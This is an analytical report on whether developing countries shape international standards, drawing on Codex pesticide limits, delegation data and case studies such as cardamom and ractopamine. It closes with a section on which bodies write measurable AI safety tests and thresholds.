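CircleID's *Minding the Gap at the ITU-T* (2013) called the programme's mandate strange and denied that there was a gap between developing and developed countries as such, though it accepted that some developing countries knew little about communications standards and needed help. The ITU is also only one of the bodies that write those standards. Biometric Update noted that European and North American companies were heavily involved in others, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. A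 country could therefore gain influence in an ITU study group and still have little say over the standards for much of the equipment it buys.

### What the Doha conference decided

It is not yet public whether the Plenipotentiary Conference revised Resolution 123 when it met in Doha in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the record of what they agreed. The ITU has posted a provisional version of them but restricts it to authorised users. The latest public text of Resolution 123 is in the Final Acts of the previous conference, held in Bucharest (ITU, 2022).

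The priorities announced in Doha include support for international AI standards and help for developing countries to build the skills "to benefit from AI", according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026). They do not mention the standardization gap. A country could receive that help and become better at using AI without proposing a clause in a standard.

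## Why does a seat at the table often fail to change the text?

Programmes at Codex, ISO and the ITU brought more delegates from poorer countries to meetings, but there are few clear cases of texts that changed as a result. This is partly because most decisions are shaped before the full committee meets. A delegate who joins the drafting may still lack data, laboratory equipment, colleagues, independence from companies, or clear instructions from home. Nearly all the evidence on these obstacles comes from Codex, and much of it describes who takes part without tracing what they changed.

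### Companies own much of the data

A delegate who wants to change a number in a food standard usually needs measurements to support it. For pesticides, the number is a maximum residue limit, the most of a chemical that may remain in a food. An expert panel run by FAO and WHO assesses the risks, and the Codex pesticide committee then proposes a limit. The panel depends heavily on data from pesticide manufacturers.

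In *The Internationalization of Bias*, Perlman (2023) argues that companies can use this dependence to turn safety rules against cheap products. When a pesticide's patent expires, other firms can sell copies, and the company that invented it earns less. That company may then gain if regulators restrict the old product and farmers have to buy a newer, patented one. It can tell regulators about the old product's dangers, although this may hurt its reputation, or it can withhold favourable data, which works when the rules treat missing evidence as a sign of danger.

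Under the Codex rules described in *Handbook of Good Practices for Participation in Codex Alimentarius Meetings* (Catalani, 2009), a pesticide comes up for reassessment if its limits have gone 15 years without a significant review. Once it is on the priority list, countries have four years to decide whether to submit the data the experts want. If nobody does, Codex withdraws the limits. The handbook, written for the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture, warns that this is sure to affect generic pesticides that developing countries use on minor crops.

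Perlman first tested the argument in the United States, using changes to residue limits between 1996 and 2015. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after accounting for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. In petitions to the regulator, companies also tended to ask for stricter limits on out-of-patent pesticides and looser limits on patented ones, while farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter limits on the out-of-patent products.

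Perlman then repeated the analysis for Codex, whose officials are further from any one country's politics, and found that the tendency to tighten limits on out-of-patent products was at least as strong. Developing countries and generic producers tried to fight the restrictions, but the innovative companies blocked their efforts.

The statistics cannot fully rule out an innocent explanation, because older pesticides may be more harmful in ways that the safety measures miss. In a 2024 review, *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, Winslett praises the study but says it engages too little with rival explanations. Winslett also describes a test on American drug companies, where the tactic appeared in only nine of about 200 cases and worked in three. A company may also fail to test an old pesticide simply because it sees no profit in doing so, though a farmer who relies on the product loses the limit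 whatever the company's reason.

Generic producers could supply the missing data, but they may each wait for someone else to pay. Suppose the studies for one old pesticide cost $2 million, and five producers would each earn $600,000 from keeping its limits. Together they would earn $3 million, but none would pay for the studies alone. A delegate from a country that uses the pesticide can explain this to the committee but may still have no data to submit when the four years run out.

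This can affect crops that earn export income. The International Nut and Dried Fruit Council's *New MRLs were proposed for various commodities* reports that Codex will revoke all its limits for carbendazim, a fungicide, at the pesticide committee's next session unless someone submits toxicological data. The limits cover grapes, peanuts, apricots, plums and tree nuts.

Richer countries can also affect which products the experts assess, and when. The US Department of Agriculture reported that the United States had nominated three of the five new compounds the expert panel reviewed in 2021. It also helped support an extra panel meeting that May, which reviewed new uses of 30 compounds and avoided delays to their limits. Under the definition used here, bringing a standard forward counts as influence, and the United States did this largely outside the committee's meetings.

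Poorer countries are still trying to influence the rule itself. *Management of unsupported compounds without public health concern(s) scheduled for periodic review* lists Chile as the leader of a Codex working group on pesticides that lack data support, with Australia, Costa Rica, India and Kenya as co-hosts. The group's terms of reference (Codex Alimentarius, 2025) asked it to clarify how Codex should treat such pesticides when they raise no public health concern, and to report to the committee's 2026 session. The members leading this work already have enough staff and expertise to run a working group, but many of the affected countries do not.

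Money could remove much of this obstacle if it paid for studies instead of travel. The Enhanced Integrated Framework's *More collaboration, studies needed to boost developing country agri-food exports* describes a residue study in Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda, supported by the Standards and Trade Development Facility, in which the governments worked with the pesticide manufacturer Corteva and the industry association CropLife International. Such projects can help farmers switch to newer, less toxic products. Codex has set few limits for these products on African speciality crops. But a manufacturer has little reason to help pay for data on a rival's cheap generic. Public money would probably have to cover those studies, and they might still show that the old pesticide is unsafe.

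### The test may need equipment that a country lacks

A standard may also specify how laboratories must measure something, and the choice of method can determine who can comply. Suppose a standard allows 0.01 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of fruit, but an exporting country's laboratory cannot detect less than 0.05 milligrams. Even if the fruit is well within the limit, the laboratory can report only that the residue is below 0.05 milligrams, so the exporter has to pay a foreign laboratory or risk losing the sale.

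According to Catalani, Codex members that can afford the equipment favour the more sensitive method, while developing countries that cannot guarantee the required values may oppose it. The handbook says that the worst mistake a country can make is to treat Codex as a purely technical body, because that ignores the interests behind each negotiation. This is a practitioner's warning and does not measure how often methods exclude countries, so the evidence is thinner than for pesticide data.

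Even a simple visual criterion can have the same effect. When Codex discussed its standard for oranges, many countries did not want to accept a Brazilian variety whose skin stays green when the fruit is ripe. Excluding it would have caused Brazilian growers serious losses and benefited their competitors. A colour test costs nothing to run, so laboratory funding would not have helped Brazil, which needed somebody at the meeting who knew the fruit.

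A more demanding test can also protect people in poorer countries. The Codex nutrition committee debated one such test while revising its standard for follow-up formula, a product for babies over six months and toddlers. The draft allowed formulas with less protein than the usual minimum if they had been "clinically evaluated". According to Boatwright and colleagues, an industry association wanted to replace this with "scientifically substantiated", partly because developing countries rarely run clinical trials. Vietnam and Malaysia agreed. A breastfeeding campaign network objected that manufacturers should not assess their own products. The committee kept the requirement for clinical evaluation and made national or regional authorities responsible for the evaluation.

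The stricter wording protects babies better, but a country without a suitable research hospital may have to rely on foreign trials. Its delegation then has to decide whether it wants an easier test or help meeting the harder one.

Donors already help by buying equipment, but the laboratory must then keep paying for staff, maintenance and regular testing. Kurtz counts these recurring costs separately from the initial investment. A committee can also reduce the problem by setting performance criteria, which state how accurate a result must be and let laboratories choose their equipment. A WTO presentation by Briso lists Codex guidance of this kind for pesticide testing. Such criteria help only if cheaper equipment can meet them. The same limit would apply to an AI benchmark that needed a great deal of computing power.

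### Large delegations that keep coming back

The best long-run evidence on who attends Codex meetings comes from Klotz (2018), *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*. Klotz counted by hand the delegates listed in the reports of more than 850 meetings that 43 committees held between 1963 and 2015. The dataset covers 196 states, 327 non-governmental organisations and 56 intergovernmental ones. Klotz treats Codex as a network in which actors that take part in more committees are more central.

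The United States was by far the most central state, followed by the Netherlands, Australia, France, Switzerland, Canada, Germany, Britain, Sweden and Denmark. Some non-state bodies took part in more committees than most states did, or sent more people to particular ones. An international association of agrochemical manufacturers averaged ten delegates at the pesticide committee, more than any country.

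| Codex meetings, yearly averages | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 74 | 144 |
| State delegates | 974 | 2,449 |
| Delegates from non-governmental organisations | 103 | 366 |

The number of participating states nearly doubled after the WTO agreements gave Codex standards more legal weight, and the average participating state went from sending about 13 delegates a year to 17. But Klotz found that the gap between large and small delegations had widened considerably, so a country could begin attending regularly and still fall further behind the largest delegations.

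A larger delegation can follow several negotiations at once, and it can include a toxicologist, a lawyer and someone who knows the crop. A lone delegate has to choose between the drafting group and the main meeting. Still, Klotz's paper is a preliminary draft, and it measures presence rather than influence. Its network averages go back to 1963, so they partly reflect decades when fewer states took part.

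Hosting also explains some of the pattern, because a host can send many officials without paying for flights. On average, Canada sent 14 people to the labelling committee, the United States 12 to the food hygiene committee and Germany nine to the nutrition committee. Catalani's handbook lists each country as its committee's host. ISO's environmental committee also drew more delegates from whichever region hosted it.

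Continuity may matter as much as size. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) recorded attendance at the nutrition committee's 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019, which covered much of the work on follow-up formula.

| Sessions attended, out of 11 | Codex members |
|---|---|
| 9–11 | 37 |
| 6–8 | 20 |
| 3–5 | 28 |
| 1–2 | 49 |
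| None | 55 |

Some poorer countries attended regularly. India, Indonesia and Kenya came to every session, and Ghana and Nigeria came to ten, while Britain came to only six. But some of the countries that later argued hard over the labelling rules had missed years of the discussion. Burkina Faso, for example, attended in 2009 but not again until 2017. Its delegates would have had to learn from documents what other countries had agreed in their absence and which objections had failed.

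Five private-sector representatives attended throughout. Three of them worked for suppliers to the food industry, such as makers of vitamins and flavourings. Others moved between national delegations, companies and observer organisations, and kept their knowledge of the negotiations when they changed roles.

Travel money can help here if it pays for the same person for long enough. New Zealand proposed the formula revision in 2010, and the committee had not finished it by November 2022. The first Codex fund supported its poorest recipients for seven years and others for less, so a country could have used up its allowance before the work ended. Funding one expert from the first proposal to the final text would suit this kind of negotiation better than spreading trips over many committees. A small country still could not match an American delegation of 14, but neighbouring countries could divide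 the drafting groups among themselves.

### Companies inside national delegations

Codex lets governments include company representatives in their delegations as advisers. Companies can also attend through trade associations, which have observer status and may speak but not vote. Three studies of the nutrition committee show how many people from industry attend by either route.

Boatwright and colleagues found that 44.7 per cent of the delegations attending came from high-income countries and 6.8 per cent from low-income ones. These figures count delegations, so they do not show how many people each group of countries sent.

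*What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021) counted everyone at the 2019 session and found almost as many people from industry as officials from national governments, FAO, WHO and the Codex secretariat combined. The percentages in the three studies differ because the studies count different groups.

| Study | Group counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
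| Boatwright and colleagues, 2015–2019 | People in national delegations | 28.5% |
| Boatwright and colleagues, 2015–2019 | Observers | 70.8% |
| Silva and colleagues, 2009–2019 | All participants | 42% |
| Russ and colleagues, 2019 | All participants | More than 40% |

By comparison, health ministries supplied 21.9 per cent of the people in national delegations, and civil society groups 1.1 per cent.

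Some of the largest industry shares were in rich countries' delegations. Silva and colleagues found that private interests supplied an average of 68 per cent of Germany's delegates and 59 per cent of Switzerland's. But companies also had representatives in poorer countries' delegations. Nestlé was in the Swiss, German and Kenyan delegations, among others, and Mead Johnson was in those of Brazil, Indonesia and Colombia. The private sector supplied Ecuador's whole delegation in 2016 and Sudan's in 2018, yet an attendance count would record both delegations as participation by poorer countries.

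Governments can have good reasons to bring companies with them. A manufacturer may know whether a factory can meet a proposed limit, and a country may want to protect jobs in an export industry. Catalani accepts private advisers but recommends against letting them represent a country. The danger is greatest when a ministry has no staff who can check what the adviser says.

It is harder to show that industry delegates changed their countries' positions. The fiercest argument over follow-up formula concerned cross-promotion, in which companies give toddler milk and infant formula similar names and packaging so that advertising one also promotes the other. The WHO opposes this in its guidance, and Mali, Burkina Faso, Cambodia and others wanted the standard to prohibit it by name. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term and that using it could create unnecessary trade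 barriers.

In 2019 Australia proposed different wording. Eleven countries that had supported the ban, among them Mali, Burkina Faso, Kenya and Norway, then agreed to drop the explicit term "in the spirit of compromise". They still got part of what they wanted, because the committee kept a prohibition on cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers on formula for older infants.

The presence of industry delegates does not explain this outcome well. Boatwright and colleagues point out that Mali and Burkina Faso changed their positions when only government ministries represented them. Kenya had criticised cross-promotion in 2017 even though its delegation included industry. The Australian proposal, advice from the labelling committee or talks with other delegates may have mattered more. Written submissions do seem to have reflected the views of whichever group had the most people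 in a delegation, but this pattern does not establish the cause.

Industry also lost some arguments. Kenya and Tanzania opposed a lower protein minimum because malnutrition was already common during weaning. Campaigners added that the research behind the lower minimum concerned European infants. The committee chose the higher minimum of 1.8 grams per 100 kilocalories, which Canada and several other members also supported. It also banned added sucrose and fructose in the products for young children, although exporting countries had opposed such restrictions. Richer countries were on both sides, so these results cannot be credited to poorer countries alone.

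Money can reduce a government's dependence on companies if it pays for an official to attend who would otherwise stay at home. It can also fund independent evidence. Helen Keller International, a health charity, gave the committee findings on formula branding in Cambodia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania. Boatwright and colleagues consider help from such groups crucial for poorer countries, but warn that this help depends on donations.

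However, a grant does not stop rich countries' delegations, or the recipient's own, from including companies. Keeping companies out would require a rule change. Russ and colleagues contrast Codex with WHO, under whose constitution delegates to the governing assembly should be technically qualified and preferably come from health ministries. A credentials committee reviews the proposed delegates before the assembly meets. A similar rule at Codex might cost little, but governments that now bring companies with them would have to agree to it.

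### The institutions behind the delegate

Even an independent delegate needs a position to defend. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that a country's influence depends on how well its institutions fit those of the international body. ISO, for example, has one member per country, so a country does well there if its companies, ministries and experts already work through a single national body, which can learn of proposals early and settle on one position. Even a rich country may learn of proposals late and arrive divided if it has many competing standards organisations.

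Büthe and Mattli developed the argument mainly by comparing Europe's coordinated systems with the more fragmented American one. It explains well why wealth does not guarantee influence, but applying it to poorer countries takes a further step. Many of them have a single national standards body, which looks like a good fit for ISO. But if few companies or laboratories send that body information, it can represent the country without knowing its needs.

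Codex's members are governments, so the fit depends largely on ministries working together. Catalani shows how a gap in national regulation can hide a problem from the delegation. If a country does not regulate a contaminant, its inspectors do not test for it, so the country has no data and may wrongly conclude that a new Codex proposal does not affect it. The handbook recommends asking the control agencies and scientific authorities first, and bringing in the environment ministry when the contaminant comes from pollution.

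A country's position can also depend on which ministry represents it. In the nutrition committee, ministries other than health supplied 37.2 per cent of national delegation members, well above the health ministries' share. An agriculture or trade official may see a formula standard mainly as an export matter. Delegations also changed from year to year, so a country could raise a health concern at one session and send someone with different priorities to the next.

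A country with a seat at the table can still face pressure from abroad, as Thailand did. It attended all 11 sessions of the Codex nutrition committee, always with some private-sector delegates. In 2015 its government was planning a law to restrict the marketing of milk products for infants and young children. Russ and colleagues counted 21 interventions against the plan at the WTO over 20 months, from the United States, the European Union, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Almost all of them questioned the scientific basis or said that the law departed from Codex standards.

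Thailand's final law allowed advertising of food for young children and cut the maximum prison sentence from three years to one. In the Codex debates of 2018 and 2019, Thailand then sided with the exporters, who argued that toddler products were not breast-milk substitutes. Trade pressure, companies in the delegation and disagreement between ministries could each have contributed, but it is unclear from the records which mattered most. Thailand already had a seat and the money to fill it, so more travel grants would have done little to change its delegates' position.

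Money can pay for the staff and meetings that ministries need to agree on a position, as the second Codex fund tried to do. It helps much less when the trade ministry outranks the health ministry, or when the government fears losing an export market. Legal help with answering trade complaints might be more useful to a government with that fear than another training course, because the government could then judge whether the threat to its exports was serious.

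Complying with existing rules also takes money that poorer countries could spend on shaping new ones. Kurtz cites an estimate that a typical developing country would need $130 million to carry out three of the WTO agreements, including the one on food safety. That was more than the annual development budget of most of the least developed members. A finance ministry facing such a bill may reasonably decide that a Codex office can wait, or that educating girls would bring a better return.

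## When have poorer countries changed what a standard says?

Poorer countries have changed Codex texts several times, usually on a crop they export or a food their own people eat. Participation funding clearly helped with large cardamom and coffee, but its role in the other cases is uncertain. The evidence is limited to a handful of Codex cases, and much of it comes from organisations or delegations with a stake in the outcome.

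### Bhutan's cardamom standard

Bhutan, India and Nepal are the main exporters of large cardamom, a smoky relative of green cardamom. FAO reports that at the closing meeting of their joint project under the second Codex fund, the three countries realised they could propose Codex work to help their own farmers, and Bhutan decided to propose a standard for the spice.

The Codex committee on spices accepted the idea in early 2024, with Bhutan and Nepal leading the work. India later joined Nepal as co-chair, with Bhutan as chair, and the committee agreed the text in October 2025. The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted it in Geneva in July 2026, according to JKBFSL's *Standards for Large Cardamom, Coriander and Vanilla finalised by India-Hosted Codex Committee* (2026). That was about two and a half years after the committee first accepted the idea. Wieck and Grant's *Codex in Motion* gives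 4.2 years as the average for a Codex standard.

The fund's project paid for workshops and practical training between 2019 and 2023, including sessions on leadership and risk analysis. India led the project and trained officials from the other two countries, according to FAO's *Codex Trust Fund strengthens regional capacity in South Asia* (2025). India had also donated to the Codex funds since 2012. Neither of FAO's accounts identifies who supplied the measurements behind the standard.

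India had also sought the committee that handled the proposal. It first asked for a Codex committee on spices in 2012, when several delegations wanted a clearer scope. It tried again the following year and worked with the United States and others on the terms of reference. The Commission then set up the committee with India in the chair, according to USDA's *36th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2013), a report on the American delegation's work. This may show more influence than the cardamom standard does, because the committee gave a whole group of products a regular place on the Codex agenda. India was a large exporter with its own food safety administration, and there is no sign that it needed a grant.

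By the time Bhutan had a proposal, a neighbour that grew the same crop was running the relevant committee. Other members also wanted help with drafting. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 7th Session* (2024) notes that two members had drafted most of the committee's earlier standards and that the United States wanted others to share the work.

Without the fund, India might have proposed the standard itself. It took on a standard for coriander at the same 2024 meeting, and an Indian announcement reproduced in TaxTMI's *Standards for Large Cardamom, Coriander and Vanilla Finalised by India-Hosted Codex Committee* (2026) presents all three new spice standards as a boost to India's exports. In that case, Codex would eventually have had a standard anyway, and the project would have changed only who led the work and perhaps when it happened. Comparing Bhutan's first draft with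 other members' comments and the adopted text would show whether Bhutan also shaped the content.

### A limit for cinnamon

In 2004 the European Union found sulphur dioxide in consignments of Sri Lankan cinnamon, and its food rules kept a sizeable share of the country's cinnamon out of the EU market. In July 2006 the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a limit of 150 milligrams of sulphites, including sulphur dioxide, per kilogram of herbs and spices. The EU changed its own rules to match later that year.

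Sri Lanka is the most likely source of the proposal. Wieck and Grant explain that a trade problem reaches Codex only after companies take it to their government and the government raises it with the other members. But the limit applies to all herbs and spices, so other exporters may have asked for it too. The sequence of events does not show who supplied the safety data or paid for the delegates. Sri Lanka's cinnamon crop was worth $32 million in 2000, and the country exported most of it, so the industry could have justified a delegate's fare without a grant.

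From 2007, Sri Lanka's cinnamon exports to the EU grew by more than 10 per cent a year on average, a rate that would have roughly tripled them by 2019. But exports to the United States also more than tripled over about the same period, and those to Mexico grew about two and a half times. Rising world demand could therefore explain much of the increase in Europe, although Wieck and Grant say a separate statistical analysis supports their findings.

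The quick adoption of a useful standard doesn't necessarily show that an exporter influenced it. In 2008 American authorities traced a salmonella outbreak, which made nearly 60 people ill in the United States and Canada, to a melon producer in Honduras. Codex adopted guidance on melon hygiene in 2012, less than two years after it was proposed. Honduras needed the guidance to reassure its customers, but the United States had just as much reason to want it.

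### Coffee, stevia and food for young children

The 2009 code of practice on ochratoxin A in coffee resulted from FAO's global project with producer countries. As a code of practice, it recommends ways to prevent contamination, which growers can partly control, and does not set a maximum level that their coffee must meet. An importing country could still set its own limit and reject coffee from a farm that had followed the code.

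Outside money was probably more necessary here than for cinnamon, because the project brought the producers together before Codex had a text. The same approach soon spread to cocoa. Codex approved work on a code for ochratoxin A in cocoa in July 2012 and adopted the code a year later.

Paraguay's proposal concerned stevioside, a sweetener from the stevia plant, which is native to the country. In 2011, the Commission adopted maximum levels for steviol glycosides, the family of sweeteners that includes stevioside. Paraguay stood to gain from a larger market for its crop, but so did foreign food companies such as Cargill and Coca-Cola, which had launched a stevia sweetener in 2008. Codex also requires toxicological studies before it sets limits for an additive, and whoever paid for those studies may have affected the outcome more than Paraguay did. Paraguay can therefore claim some credit for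 putting the subject on the agenda, but its effect on the limits is uncertain.

Ghana's revision of the guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants and young children had less to do with exports. These foods add nutrients to a child's diet during weaning, and families often depend on local cereals and pulses for them. The Commission adopted the revised guidelines in July 2013 and changed "supplementary" to "complementary" in the title. USDA reports that several delegations wanted to ban certain ingredients, including defatted cottonseed flour and foods derived from modern biotechnology. The members instead asked producers, in a new sentence, to consider "local conditions and requirements" before using flour from oil seeds. The United States accepted the text but registered a reservation about the word "requirements".

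The added sentence allows for countries with different crops and rules, but it came from the Commission's debate, so it may not have been Ghana's idea. Ghana's claim is that it started the revision. It also had more experience with Codex than many low-income countries. Earlier travel grants, including Britain's, may have helped Ghana become able to lead such work, but it is unclear who paid for the revision itself.

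### Delaying a text

Countries can also influence a standard by preventing or postponing a decision. In 2013 the Commission was due to give final approval to new limits for lead in fruit juices, canned fruit and canned vegetables. Several developing countries objected that the data were limited and did not represent all regions. The Commission gave the limits only preliminary approval and asked the objectors to commit to supplying data within a year, so that the committee could reconsider the limits in 2015.

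This case meets the definition of influence more clearly than some of the successful proposals, because the American delegation recorded both the original plan and the reason for the change. But the delay alone did not change the limits. To change them, the objecting countries needed laboratories that could test enough juice and canned food within a year. Travel grants could help a country object, but it would also need money for testing to support its objection with data.

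Latin American and Near Eastern countries won a less useful delay over a standard for processed cheese. The Codex Commission agreed in 2012 to stop work on the standard, but a year later these countries persuaded it to set up a group, co-chaired by New Zealand and Uruguay, to study the question again. Codex abandoned the standard in 2017, after more than ten years of discussion.

### The ractopamine vote

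Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more lean meat. Its proposed residue limits had awaited final adoption since 2010. In 2011 the United States asked for a vote, but members voted 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, against holding one that year, according to a footnote in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012).

At the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 2012, Ghana asked for a vote on limits for a veterinary growth-promoting drug, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The delegations decided by 68 to 64 to hold the vote, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* gives the same result and adds that seven members abstained. If one supporter of the limits had voted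 against them, the result would have been a tie.

Developing countries were on both sides. Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines supported the limits, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012). The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India, Iran, Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe among the opponents. The trade press presented the result as what most countries outside Europe wanted, while the EU stressed that the world's most populous nations had sided with it. Both could be right, because each country has one vote regardless of its population.

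No public list establishes how each country voted, but the totals allow a rough estimate. The EU said its camp included close to 45 European countries. If all of them voted against, only about 22 of the 67 opposing votes came from elsewhere. There are too few rich countries outside Europe to account for most of the 69 votes in favour, so developing countries probably cast the majority of those votes and decided the result, although they did not all vote the same way.

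The argument was partly about science and partly about what Codex should consider. Supporters said the joint expert committee had reviewed the drug three times and found the proposed limits safe. They feared that rejecting its advice would weaken Codex standards in trade law. Opponents raised consumer concerns and objected to drugs used only to promote growth. China was especially worried about residues in lungs, which many of its people eat, and had submitted its own studies of pigs.

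The experts examined the Chinese data in 2010 and confirmed their earlier limits. They acknowledged that there was little information on lungs, but calculated that eating them did not raise a health concern, according to an extract from the Commission's official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). China failed to get the limits changed even though it had data, trained scientists and the world's largest pork industry.

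India opposed the limits but did not get the result it wanted, even though Sanjay Dave of India chaired the Commission at the time. Ghana had more visible influence on the procedure, since it asked for the vote that ended the deadlock. But the residue levels came from the experts' assessment. Poorer countries helped make the decision, but there is little sign that those in the majority shaped the levels.

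Travel grants could have affected such a close result. The first Codex fund was still operating in 2012, and two more delegations opposed to the limits would have produced a tie. But the ballot was secret, so researchers cannot link grants to votes, and extra grants could have brought more supporters of the limits as easily as more opponents.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Who started or led the action | Known outside support | Result |
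|---|---|---|---|
| Large cardamom | Bhutan, with India and Nepal | Second Codex fund and India | Standard adopted in 2026 |
| Ochratoxin A in coffee | FAO, with producer countries | FAO project | Code of practice adopted in 2009 |
| Sulphites in cinnamon | Probably Sri Lanka | Unclear | Limit adopted in 2006 |
| Stevioside | Paraguay | Unclear | Limits adopted in 2011 |
| Supplementary foods | Ghana | Earlier travel support; unclear for the revision | Revised guidelines adopted in 2013 |
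| Lead in juice and canned food | Several developing countries | Unclear | Final adoption postponed in 2013 |
| Ractopamine | Ghana asked for the vote | Unclear | Limits adopted in 2012 |

In all five cases that began with a proposal, the countries involved knew the product well, so they had something useful to offer even when they had few staff. The subject was also easier to defend at home, because a ministry could point to particular farmers or children who would benefit. Countries had the same advantages with panela, an unrefined cane sugar common in Latin America, but Codex gave up on its draft standard in 2019, six years after it won preliminary approval.

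An export interest helped sustain four of the five efforts, though Ghana's work shows that a domestic health problem can also be enough. But what helps a country's exports may do little for its poorest farmers. Nelson points out in *International Rules, Food Safety and the Poor Developing Country Livestock Producer* that most poor livestock producers do not export, and that their governments' interests may differ from theirs.

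These cases cannot show that a country needs its own data to change a standard, partly because evidence about who supplied the data is missing for most of the successful proposals. China supplied its own data and lost. The countries that objected to the lead limits won a delay by criticising data that others had supplied. In 2024 the spice committee halved the permitted levels of certain defects in turmeric to match its ginger standard. The United States objected that no data supported the change and offered values from its spice trade association, but the committee did not use them. Data probably matter more for a toxic residue, which an expert panel assesses, than for a quality requirement that members can settle among themselves.

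Regional coalitions work when the members want the same thing. Bhutan, India and Nepal all stood to gain from a cardamom standard. Cocoa producers, however, had conflicting interests over cadmium, a toxic metal that cocoa trees absorb from the soil, and more money for joint meetings would not have removed that conflict. Ecuador, Ghana and Brazil led a working group on limits for chocolate, and in 2019 the committee agreed on 0.3 milligrams per kilogram for products with less than 30 per cent cocoa, though the EU and Norway wanted 0.1. Some African countries then objected in the Commission that the limit was too loose, because their exports already met the EU's stricter rules and a looser standard would help their competitors. The Commission withheld final adoption that year.

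Several years of work by the same people probably help too, but the evidence is weaker. Nelson distinguishes "repeat players" from countries that only occasionally take part, and suggests that regional organisations can give the latter some of the same advantages. The committee accepted Bhutan's proposal about five years after Bhutan's project began. Samuel Sefa-Dedeh of Ghana was a vice-chair of the Commission for two years before it adopted the supplementary foods guidelines. Sri Lanka, by contrast, had a Codex limit about two years after its shipments were blocked. A country may not need such long involvement when a trade dispute is urgent and the remedy is simple.

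Weak opposition may explain these successes as much as any of these conditions. The cardamom standard threatened no major exporter, and rich members were glad to have someone else draft it. In the dispute over follow-up formula, poorer countries faced exporters with large sales at stake and had to give up the wording they wanted. The successful cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a grant would help a poor country against determined, well-resourced opponents.

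### Successes are a selected sample

These cases are known largely because someone had a reason to publicise them. FAO publishes success stories about the countries that the second fund supported, and India's announcement of the new spice standards stressed its own achievement. Proposals that fail attract less publicity. For example, FAO's *CCSCH8 / "We worked hard and we have achieved results!"* briefly mentions that the meeting that agreed the cardamom text also sent a Brazilian-led draft standard for cinnamon back for redrafting.

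Counting only the famous cases could make influence look easier to obtain than it is, but it could also miss some of the influence poorer countries have. A delegate who persuades a working group to change one number in an early draft may never appear in a success story, even if that change matters more than a whole new standard for a minor crop.

Researchers could correct for much of this by starting with all proposals instead of only the successful ones. Wieck and Grant's annual figures add up to about 160 approved proposals for new work and about 330 adopted standards between 2010 and 2019. For each proposal, researchers could record who made it, whether that country had received a grant, who supplied data and what happened to the text. They would also need to include proposals that committees rejected before the Commission saw them. Even if funded countries' proposals succeeded no more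 often than those of similar unfunded countries, the grants might still have mattered by increasing the number of proposals. Researchers cannot detect either effect by comparing only cardamom, coffee and cinnamon.

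## Who is writing the measurable requirements for AI safety?

Companies, benchmark developers and government institutes in a few rich countries seem to write most of the tests and thresholds for AI safety. Formal standards committees have so far concentrated on how organisations should manage AI and how testers should work, although they have begun to cite tests made elsewhere. Developing countries make up about a third of the main international committee's members but hold few of its leadership posts. The evidence on members and posts is fairly good, but there is much less on who wrote particular clauses because the working drafts are not public.

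### A process to follow or a test to pass

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to define a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems, follow it and keep records. An auditor can check whether the organisation did this. But each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two organisations could comply while tolerating very different failures.

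A measurable clause leaves the company less to decide. An invented example might read: "The system shall give an unsafe answer to no more than 1 per cent of the 10,000 prompts in dataset D, as judged by grader G." It specifies a metric (the share of unsafe answers), a dataset, a grading method and a pass threshold. Anyone with access to the system, the prompts and the grader can check whether the system passes. The Codex limit of 150 milligrams of sulphites per kilogram of spices works in much the same way.

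The ISO and IEC committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has published little that comes close to a measurable safety requirement. It issued eight documents in the year to September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). One defines measurable characteristics of the data used in machine learning. The others include guidance on impact assessment, rules for auditors, techniques for reducing bias, and overviews of explainability and environmental effects. The committee mentions no pass threshold in its summaries of these documents.

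SC 42 has good reason not to set a single acceptable error rate, because its standards are meant for use across many industries. An error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be fatal in cancer scans, so specialists in each field are better placed to choose the number. However, no such specialist committee has long experience with the most capable general-purpose models, and the companies that build them have set their own thresholds.

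### Where tests and thresholds come from

| Body | What it contributes | How a poorer country can take part |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee | Management standards, test methods, some metrics | Its national standards body can join and vote |
| JTC 21, the European committee for the EU AI Act | Standards that help companies show they comply with the Act | Only European standards bodies are full members |
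| ITU-T | Recommendations on AI in telecommunications and related fields | Its government can submit contributions |
| NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary risk guidance, measurement research, model tests | It can comment on public drafts |
| Government AI security institutes | Tests of the most capable models | It can set up an institute and seek joint work |
| Benchmark consortia | Datasets, metrics, grading methods | Its researchers can join working groups |
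| AI companies | Thresholds for adding safeguards or holding back a model | It has no formal route |

JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their full members come from 34 European countries, including middle-income countries such as Serbia, North Macedonia and Turkey. Kenya and India cannot join on the same terms. Once the European Commission formally accepts a JTC 21 standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. A software firm in Nairobi with European customers may therefore have to follow a standard that Kenya's standards body could not vote on.

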